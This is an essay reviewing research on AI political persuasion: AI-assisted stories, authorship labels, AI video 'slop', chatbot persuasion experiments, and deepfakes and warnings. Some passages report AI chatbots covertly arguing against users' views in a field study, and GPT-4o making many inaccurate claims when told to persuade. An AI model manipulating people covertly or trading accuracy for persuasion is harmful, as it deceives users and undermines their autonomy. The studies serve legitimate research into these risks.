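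Support for the policy shifted far more on satellites than on science funding. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants who wrote about the attack rated the priority of cybersecurity grants at 74, against 62 in both comparison groups. The most likely explanation is that few people already had an opinion on satellite security. Among eight million American news stories over two years, the researchers found 493 that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. On science funding, participants who already knew something about the issue barely changed their attitudes, while those who knew little moved by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. By this reasoning, a story about an obscure regulation should change attitudes more than one about a governor whom voters have been judging for years.

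Closeness seemed to account for more of the effect on attitudes than absorption did, and once the researchers controlled for closeness, the personalised stories no longer increased absorption. But because they measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time, they could not tell which came first.

The experiments also can't show how much of the effect was due to AI, because no group wrote about the same event without AI help. Participants accepted only 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions, about 17 per cent, and those who accepted more AI text were no more persuaded. The AI mostly supplied physical detail and left the feelings to the participants, as the researchers had instructed. Some of its contributions were counterproductive. One suggestion had a participant phoning an aunt who had died, and many participants found the 14-month wait unbelievable.

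Writing about one's own life for six or seven minutes takes far more attention than watching a clip, and participants had agreed to do it as part of a study. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written stories whose readers could leave at any time. An American school district was redrawing the boundaries that decide which school each child attends, and residents had sent in thousands of comments. The team used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to combine 2,480 of them into 124 first-person stories, which staff checked before publishing. Over four months the website had 2,183 visits, averaging 6.2 minutes.

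These readers spent a long time on AI-written stories, but they had a strong reason to care because the boundaries affected their own schools. In a separate experiment, Overney and colleagues compared stories built mainly on experiences with stories built mainly on opinions. The experience-based stories produced more respect and trust towards people with different views, but did not change participants' positions on diversity in education.

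### What happens when people learn that AI was the author?

Knowing that AI made something can put people off, but the effect on enjoyment is often too small to detect. The clearest tests keep the text the same and change only the label. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Claude write two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words. They told some readers that an American fiction writer wrote the stories, told others that Claude did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On a 7-point scale averaging creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.7 with the human label, 4.5 with the AI label and 4.4 with no label, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

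The label did change how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for the AI. Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, so an AI label might reduce enjoyment indirectly, but people may equally assume that a story they like took a long time to write. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when the label named Claude, while AI enthusiasts were not.

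With 254 readers, the experiment could have missed a small penalty. It also excluded 43 of the original 300 readers because they could not remember who the supposed author was. People scrolling through a feed probably notice labels even less, so the effect there could be smaller.

In two studies, people rated jokes about the same whether they thought AI or a person had written them. In their second experiment, Bower and Steyvers showed 83 people human-written jokes and told them that some came from AI. The jokes scored 2.8 out of 5 under either label. *A funny companion* (2025) also found no reliable difference. Its participants rated jokes 1.9 points above unfunny control items when told the jokes came from AI, and 1.6 points above when told a person had written them.

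Other work does find a penalty for the AI label. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu said that people dislike a story they believe AI wrote, whether or not it did. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people and AI judges choose between a passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau and an imitation by GPT-4. Swapping the authorship labels shifted people's choices, and shifted the AI judges' choices even more.

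How readers encounter the label may explain some of this disagreement. Readers who compare two passages side by side, one marked human and the other AI, have an obvious reason to use the label. Todasco and Cesare's readers judged a single story, which is closer to how people come across a clip online. The setting may matter too. Participants in Overney and colleagues' experiment criticised the use of AI to write the stories, but residents of the district mostly accepted it because there were thousands of comments to summarise.

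In the As-If Machine experiments, participants knew that they were writing with AI, and the stories made the issue feel closer even to those with a low opinion of AI. People who dislike AI can therefore still become involved in an AI-assisted story, at least when the story is about them. Whether an AI label makes a political message less persuasive is a separate question from whether it makes the message less entertaining.

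### What a view count can show

Some AI-made stories already have very large audiences. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a 60-second video about a poor ginger cat with a human body. His partner is tired of poverty, so he saves every coin to buy her a ring, but she leaves him for a rich white cat with a luxury car. The video, part of a genre of AI cat melodramas with recurring characters, had 186.5 million views.

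People often call such videos "AI slop", a term for cheap, mass-produced AI content. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments from 2023 to October 2025 that used the phrase. The complaints included distorted bodies, cruelty to animals and plots in which characters suddenly became rich or changed location without explanation. Incoherent plots came up in 63 of the posts and comments, and enjoyment in 68. Some people called the videos funny, cute or a guilty pleasure, and one claimed to "ironically never skip" them. Because Li and Banks searched for an insult, critics are probably overrepresented in their sample, so it can't show how many viewers enjoy the videos.

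A view count can't show whether anybody became absorbed in the story, because a view records only that the video played. The Reddit users complained that autoplay started videos they had not chosen and that the platforms kept recommending slop after repeated clicks on "not interested". They also suspected bots of inflating the numbers, although Li and Banks did not test this. People may also watch because the video is bizarre, or to make fun of it.

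Suppose, using invented proportions, that half of the cat video's views were repeats or bots and that one in ten of the remaining viewers watched to the end. About 9 million people would still have finished it, a huge audience for a minute of animation. But the view count wouldn't show how many of them cared about the ginger cat. Better evidence would include how many viewers finished the video, how many looked for the next episode, and how absorbed they said they were.

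Among the skills political entertainment needs, the evidence is strongest that AI can write a funny caption on a familiar subject and a short story that holds a reader for a few minutes. Its ability to sustain a serial is still an assumption, because none of these experiments followed an audience from one episode to the next. Its ability to joke about a named politician and amuse people who might vote for that politician is also an assumption. A campaign can avoid some of the uncertainty by having people write the jokes and using AI only for the pictures and voices. The quality of the humour would then depend on the writers, and AI would mainly make production cheaper and faster.

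## Does AI entertainment persuade more than AI argument?

No known experiment compares AI-made satire with an AI-written argument on the same issue. The closest ones mostly compare ways of arguing within a chatbot conversation, or compare a chatbot with human persuaders and campaign videos. Satire experiments have compared jokes with serious messages, both written by people, and found little difference in persuasion on average. The As-If Machine experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI-assisted stories with other stories, not with arguments.

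These experiments suggest that an AI argument persuades the people who sit through it far more than a short clip is likely to, but few people sit through one outside paid studies. Entertainment may therefore have a larger total effect on an electorate, even if it persuades each viewer less.

### Stories and facts in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model that was trying to change their view, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions for each conversation.

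| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 points |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | +1.37 at most |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people | +1.37 at most |
| Debate | Use techniques from British parliamentary debates | +1.37 at most |
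| Mega | Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 at most |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the listener's own values | Significantly worse |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | Significantly worse |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |

The basic instruction moved people 8.34 points compared with a control group, and the information instruction moved them 10.60. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points, so the storytelling instruction beat it by no more than that and trailed the information instruction by at least 0.89 points.

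Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of this. Instructions that led the model to make more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. A model telling a story has to use some of its words for characters and events, which leaves less room for claims. However, GPT-4o's claims were often wrong, and the same version's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information.

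People may overestimate how much stories persuade them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants who changed their opinions while talking to an AI rated its personal stories most persuasive, at 50 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for its logical appeals. These ratings measure how persuasive the replies seemed, not how much they changed anyone's opinion.

Delivery may matter less than the claims. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented the same facts and claims in several styles, including one that used reflective questions instead of debate. On average, people moved about 2.5 to 4 points towards the opposing argument. If a joke were only another style of presenting the same claims, it should add little, as Droog and Burgers found with their matched transcripts. But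 satire usually leaves out most of the claims as well as changing the style.

None of the eight instructions asked the model to be funny. Storytelling meant an anecdote in a conversation that was plainly about politics, so participants had good reason to be wary. A chatbot's anecdote about hospital waiting times is therefore a poor test of the theory behind entertainment-education, and an AI-made serial might do better.

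Viewers also can't ask a clip questions as they can a chatbot, so a written message is a fairer comparison for a satirical clip than a conversation is. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved people 2.94 points more than the message with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5, or 41 and 52 per cent more. That puts the message's effect at about 7 points and the conversation's at about 10.

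### Getting people to act

The advantage of facts may not extend to behaviour. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

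The second experiment compared eight strategies for prompting action, including stirring emotions, making people imagine regretting it if they did nothing, and telling them they were the kind of person who acts. All eight worked. Combining all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. Facts about the issue had the smallest effect, at 16.2 points, although they were among the best ways to change attitudes.

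The experiments provided no evidence that conversations that changed attitudes more also produced more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, even a fairly strong relationship could be missed. But the amount people said they had learned was closely related to attitude change (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) and unrelated to signing (−0.15 and −0.16), so imprecise measurement is probably not the whole explanation.

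A plain argument could therefore beat satire on every attitude scale and still be no better at getting people to act. The AI conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Much of the audience for campaign satire already agrees with it, so a clip that changes nobody's mind might still prompt some viewers to sign, donate or vote. This is a guess, because none of the strategies used humour and the AI asked people to sign, which a joke video normally doesn't.

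### Why AI is good at arguing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans had cash incentives, and the debaters also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Each effect in the table is the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat.

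| Persuader | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's figure comes from the first two experiments. In a third, the AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. In a fourth, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than canvassers whose firm had collected for that charity for years.

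The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

AI is so effective in argument because it can supply a large amount of information, but an entertainment clip has little room for claims. A 43-second video like Blakeman's drug advert holds about 110 words at normal speaking speed, and the joke takes up many of them. AI can make such a clip cheaper and its faces more lifelike, but it can't fit that much information into it.

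In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, but it agrees with the results for the eight instructions.

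### What short videos achieve

The best benchmark for a short political clip is the ordinary campaign advert. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 adverts in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In most weeks between March and November, about 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched one or two current campaign adverts, or a car insurance advert as a control, and then rated the candidates.

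The average advert moved its target's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale (about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale) in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states.

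Individual estimates varied widely. The largest was 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average, according to the paper's *Errata*. Coppock and colleagues found that chance could explain most of this variation, and they warn that if researchers published only significant results, a few adverts would look very powerful. The same caution should apply to the first experiment that finds a large effect from an AI satire clip.

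Chatbots seem to change opinions of candidates more than adverts do, but less than they change opinions on issues. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, summarise an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is about three times the advertising effect, although the advertising figure averages over all viewers and the chatbot figure covers only likely Trump voters.

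A short campaign video and a chatbot changed people's views on political issues by practically the same amount in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 5,267 people to talk to a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watch a human-made video of 30 to 60 seconds, or receive a placebo. The issues were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Kalla and two colleagues, repeated the comparison with newer models from four companies. Models differ in how persuasive they are, so a stronger one might beat the video.

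This result gives the most support to the idea that clips can compete with AI argument. But people made the videos, which argued openly for a policy. They show that short, one-way messages can persuade, and leave open whether such messages can still persuade when they are jokes.

AI-generated video may not have an advantage over text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested four ways of presenting a scenario for international relations research: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI pictures, a plain long text and a short text. Contrary to the paper's hypothesis, the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. The scenario was meant to be realistic, not entertaining, so a comic video might do better.

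### How often people meet the argument

Almost all of these experiments paid participants for their attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change when people have no choice about receiving the message. The strongest evidence on persuasion outside these conditions comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

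Researchers built a chatbot with the features of popular commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, users in one of those two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

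Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it do so. The researchers had chosen basic income because it touches on work and money, and had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. Opportunities would be scarcer for most political subjects. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, showing that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections and voting.

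Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The researchers estimate that covert persuasion moved those who received it by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The passages naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. A chatbot that argued harder would have been easier to notice, and this one's users were already more likely than the ordinary chatbot's users to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it.

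AI argument works when people agree to a long discussion of politics, but they seldom start one. The experiment included no jokes or video clips, so it did not test whether a funny message would have reached more people or persuaded them more.

### The case for something people choose to watch

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general case for entertainment. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A campaign would therefore usually gain more from a message of average persuasiveness that spreads widely than from a highly persuasive one that doesn't.

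The best field evidence concerns human video makers on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators for about five months. Some of the creators posted mainly about politics, and others mainly about subjects such as food, fashion or humour, occasionally raising a policy issue. A comparison group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics.

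Among participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the videos, those who followed either kind of progressive creator ended up with policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those who followed the non-political creators. Part of this gap came from the comparison group becoming more conservative, probably because they were spending more time on platforms where right-wing content was doing well. The progressive creators also made people about 10 percentage points more likely to give to liberal causes over conservative ones. They had no detectable effect on voting, registration or protest, which is evidence against the idea that entertaining videos easily turn supporters into activists.

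The mostly non-political creators influenced policy views about as much as the political ones while making far less political content, so each of their political videos probably had more influence. Participants also found the non-political creators more informative and trustworthy. Another group received emails and text messages summarising the policy messages that many of these creators covered, and the summaries generally had smaller effects than the videos.

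That is the closest field comparison between entertaining accounts and plain text, but it is imperfect. The payments made people watch, and reading a text message takes less attention than answering a quiz. The influence also seemed to depend on followers' trust in a particular person, and was largest among those who felt most connected to the creators. An AI account might earn that attachment over months, but a single deep roast probably could not.

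### An illustrative calculation

The average shift across the public is the share of people reached multiplied by the average shift among those reached.

- **Conversation:** 2 per cent of the public accept a conversation that moves them 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.
- **Clip:** 60 per cent of the public watch a clip. To produce the same average shift, it must move each viewer by 0.2 ÷ 0.60 = 0.33 points.

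The clip can be 30 times weaker per person and still match the conversation's total effect. The required effect per person is about a quarter of the 1.2 points by which the average 2016 advert moved candidates' ratings, but it rises quickly if fewer people watch.

| Share of the public who watch | Shift needed per viewer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 points |
| 20% | 1 point |
| 5% | 4 points |
| 2% | 10 points |

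The 60 per cent is the most doubtful input, because few political clips reach anywhere near that many people. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) examined 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.9 per cent of the election images as deepfakes, a term they use for AI-generated images generally. Most were harmless or non-political, and the harmful ones drew 0.1 per cent of all views on X. That figure doesn't show what share of people saw them, and a campaign could reach more people with many clips than with one. Even so, if 5 per cent of the public watched, the clip would need to move each viewer more than three times as much as the average advert did.

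Nobody knows how many people would accept a political conversation with an AI. The Claude figure counts conversations rather than people, and it covers only users who raised the subject themselves, so it excludes people approached by a campaign. The 10 points come from paid participants. Velez and colleagues expect users who bring up politics to follow it more closely than most, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

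The clip's effect per viewer is also unknown, and an effect of 0.33 points would be very hard to measure. If viewers' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple experiment would need almost 90,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The clip could also move viewers in different directions. Suppose half of the 60 per cent already lean towards the campaign and move 1 point its way, and the other half resent the clip and move 0.5 points the other way. The average shift across the public is then 0.30 × 1 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, less than the conversation achieves.

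The calculation also assumes that both effects last until polling day. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If a conversation took place a month before the election, its 10-point effect would therefore shrink to about 4 points by polling day, and the public's average shift would be 0.08 points instead of 0.2.

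No comparable figures exist for AI clips. If the effect of AI satire fades within about a week, as it did for the comedy shown to the Chilean students, a clip posted a month before polling day would have almost no influence on the vote unless the campaign kept posting more. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally assumed the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and build up over several. It is unclear whether the effects of jokes also build up, since a tenth clip about the same politician may bore people.

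## Does knowing that a clip is fake or a joke protect the viewer?

Knowing that a clip is fake weakens its influence but usually doesn't remove it. In experiments with realistic deepfakes, many people who accepted that a video was false still judged the person in it by what the video showed. No known experiment has tested this with an obviously synthetic political joke.

Viewers may notice for themselves that the events in a clip never happened, see a label identifying it as AI-made, or take it as a joke and discount it. Each of these defences can fail independently of the others. A viewer of the cartoon town hall from Blakeman's campaign could have all three and still believe the invented quotation about utility costs.

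### Noticing the fake

People rarely spot a fake that looks like ordinary political video. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment at Utah Valley University with 632 Americans. Each person watched a real or AI-generated speaker argue for or against an invented federal housing measure. The researchers then told them the video might be fake and asked them to guess. Of those who had seen a synthetic video, 16.4 per cent identified it as fake and 58.7 per cent thought it was real. People who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes guessed no better than people who knew nothing about them.

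Amacher and colleagues also conclude that the AI videos changed opinions as effectively as the real ones, but their measure can't support that. They recorded how far each person's answer moved and ignored the direction, so a viewer who turned against the pitch counted the same as one who was persuaded by it. Every group also watched a video, so the experiment can't show how much answers drift when people simply answer the same question twice. The experiment is better evidence that viewers found the synthetic speakers as trustworthy and knowledgeable as the real ones.

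Absurd deepfakes are much easier to spot than plausible ones. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments that Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. In one, people looked through eight news videos and picked out the deepfakes. Eighty-nine per cent recognised a fake of Donald Trump resigning before the election, while 21 per cent recognised one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan. Most deep roasts are closer in absurdity to the resignation video.

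Party loyalty also leads people to reject both real and fake footage. Half of the Republicans in that experiment believed a genuine clip in which Barack Obama hinted at a post-election deal with the Russian president, compared with 20 per cent of Democrats.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an AI-generated recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in 2024 as evidence against the Sudanese general al-Burhan. Commenters generally distrusted the post, but only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned AI. Most of the doubters rejected the accusation because it clashed with their political views. Someone who doubts a recording for that reason might well believe a similar one of a politician they oppose.

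### Doubted videos that still cost votes of confidence

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outlandish fake can harm its target even when viewers don't believe it. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Over one week in 2021, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys and watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

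Viewers found the fakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, yet their opinions of both politicians fell. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician, since opponents' ratings were already low. Watching the Pelosi video twice lowered opinions of her further but did not make the video more believable. Her faked words did not persuade Americans to sympathise with the riot, so the fakes changed how people felt about the politician but not their views on the issue.

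Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video, which made them believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. Others read advice on spotting false news beforehand, and it had almost no effect. The harm had largely faded by the end of the week, much as the effect of Edo Caroe's stand-up routine did among the Chilean students.

On average, viewers doubted the video and ratings fell, but the people whose ratings fell may have been the minority who believed it. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) illustrates the problem with an experiment on 1,187 people in the same two countries, in which implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat were less credible than a plausible one but did more harm to the politician's standing.

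This pattern suggests that disbelief gives little protection, but a small group of believers who react strongly could also produce it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the viewers believe the plausible fake and lower their rating by 6 points, while a fifth believe the outrageous one and lower theirs by 20. The average rating then falls by 3 points for the plausible fake and 4 for the outrageous one, even though nobody who disbelieved either video changed their mind.

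People can also doubt a video and still believe its claim. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The post contained an authentic video, the same video with a misleading caption, a crudely edited version (a "cheapfake") or a deepfake. People rated the cheapfake and the deepfake low in credibility, but both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of von der Leyen.

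### People who accepted the warning

To find out whether a fake video affects people who don't believe it, researchers have to ask each viewer whether it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) did this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. The first two, with 175 and 275 Americans, used a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official admits in a bar that he took a bribe. The third, with 223 people in Britain, used a two-minute deepfake in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat.

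Some viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The control group for the bribery story watched a version in which noise from the bar's slot machine drowned out the confession. The table gives the share of people who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Control |
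|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Not tested | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2: bribe | 86% | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| 3: eating meat | 88% | Not tested | 56% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the video's effect. Average ratings on a guilt scale from −3 to 3 were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 in the control group.

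Some of the remaining effect came from viewers who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake. They still rated Carter guiltier than the control group did, by 0.97 standard deviations, and more than half of them cited what the video showed. In the second experiment, the gap for viewers who accepted a warning was 0.44 standard deviations. Warned viewers in the first experiment also rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable for public office, the result most closely related to voting.

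The main reason for caution is that participants were judging Carter, an invented man in an invented story, and the video was almost all they knew about him. People readily call a film villain guilty without believing that the film is real, and some participants may have judged Carter the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky call this arrangement "nested fiction" and accept that it could explain part of the result, although no participant's written answers suggested confusion about it. The viewers who accepted the warning were also a self-selected group, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing everyone who read the warning with the control group.

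Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both researchers, found similar results in a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They ran two experiments in Britain with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness names a local politician as the driver. A specific warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt by roughly 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Even so, every group that saw the video in the second experiment rated him guiltier than people who had only read about the accident, by about one standard deviation or more.

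The researchers also tried discrediting the witness. One version of the video opened with a voiceover describing her as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, while another introduced her as a respected doctor. The video still had about half as much effect on viewers who got both the warning and the unflattering introduction as on those who got no warning and heard her described as a respected doctor.

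Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike an account with a gap in it. Once they discount the witness, they have no other candidate for the driver, so they continue to suspect the politician. But the comparison group had no reason to suspect him, and the warning described the video's content only as "likely to be false", so some lingering suspicion was reasonable. Campaign jokes seldom involve an unsolved event with their target as the only suspect, so this explanation may not apply to most of them.

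### Is a fake video worse than a fake headline?

The experiments above show that fake videos do harm, but not that AI makes them more harmful than older kinds of falsehood. In their other experiment, Barari, Lucas and Munger put an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, into a feed that looked like Facebook. The deepfake video deceived 42 per cent of viewers, the audio version 44 per cent and the text version 42 per cent. All the versions hurt opinions of Warren to a similar degree, and the video did not do significantly more harm than an ordinary attack advert.

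One group saw the scandal as a skit by an impersonator, the closest any of these designs comes to satire. The skit keeps the story and the mimicry but uses a human performer instead of a synthetic face. If it hurt Warren as much as the deepfake did, an open performance would be enough to do the damage, and realism would matter little. If it hurt her less, knowing it was an act would offer viewers some protection. The figures from Washington University in St. Louis are for video, audio and text, so they can't be used to make this comparison.

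Other studies have also mostly found that pictures have no general advantage over words. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, found that political cheapfakes and deepfakes were no more believable than the same falsehood in text, and that deepfakes were less believable than cheapfakes. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text, AI-generated images and real videos with false captions among 982 Americans. Only the miscaptioned video beat text, and it did so for the war in Ukraine but not for the disappearance of flight MH370.

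The Irish experiment *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* tested deepfakes of politicians closer to what a campaign volunteer could make. A first-year student made them quickly with tools freely available online, and 443 people watched, heard or read the invented stories. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, the fakes made people less willing to vote for the targeted politician but were not consistently more effective than plain text.

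*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) is the main exception. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to an innocent politician, including to voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the videos used AI or simple editing. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it, whereas fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma videos did not improve their reputations, possibly because a correction can settle a factual accusation such as corruption more easily than it can undo the shock of hearing a favourite politician defend rioters.

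Comparisons of how far people believe false headlines and false videos matter less for satire. They mostly test whether video makes a lie more believable, and a roast can work without being believed. They would also miss any extra ridicule that comes from using the politician's own face.

### Labels that name AI and warnings about motive

The European Union's AI Act and several American proposals rely on labels that disclose the use of AI. Two of the best experiments on such notices seem to contradict each other. In one, a label had no effect, while in the other, a warning cut persuasion by nearly half.

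In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and named no author to the rest. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

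Of the readers who saw the label, 94.6 per cent believed it, so they had not overlooked it. The label did not change their ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it either. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but the plausible range for the label's effect is only −1.73 to 1.96 points. A label that halved the message's influence would have reduced it by almost 5 points.

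Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a different kind of notice. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, people discussed a political topic with a chatbot that was trying to change their view. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent (plausible range 37 to 60 per cent).

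The pooled reduction was more modest in absolute terms, at about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But the percentage may understate the protection, because some of the movement in the unwarned group was probably not persuasion. The chatbot usually argued against the person's starting view, and people who give extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle when asked again, which a warning can't prevent.

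Both results can hold because the two notices give people different reasons for doubt. The label in the first experiment identified the author and even called it an expert. Someone who reads a clear argument with plausible facts has no reason to reject them just because a machine assembled them. The warning in the second experiment was about motive and the selection of facts, so it gave people a reason to be cautious even when every fact was correct.

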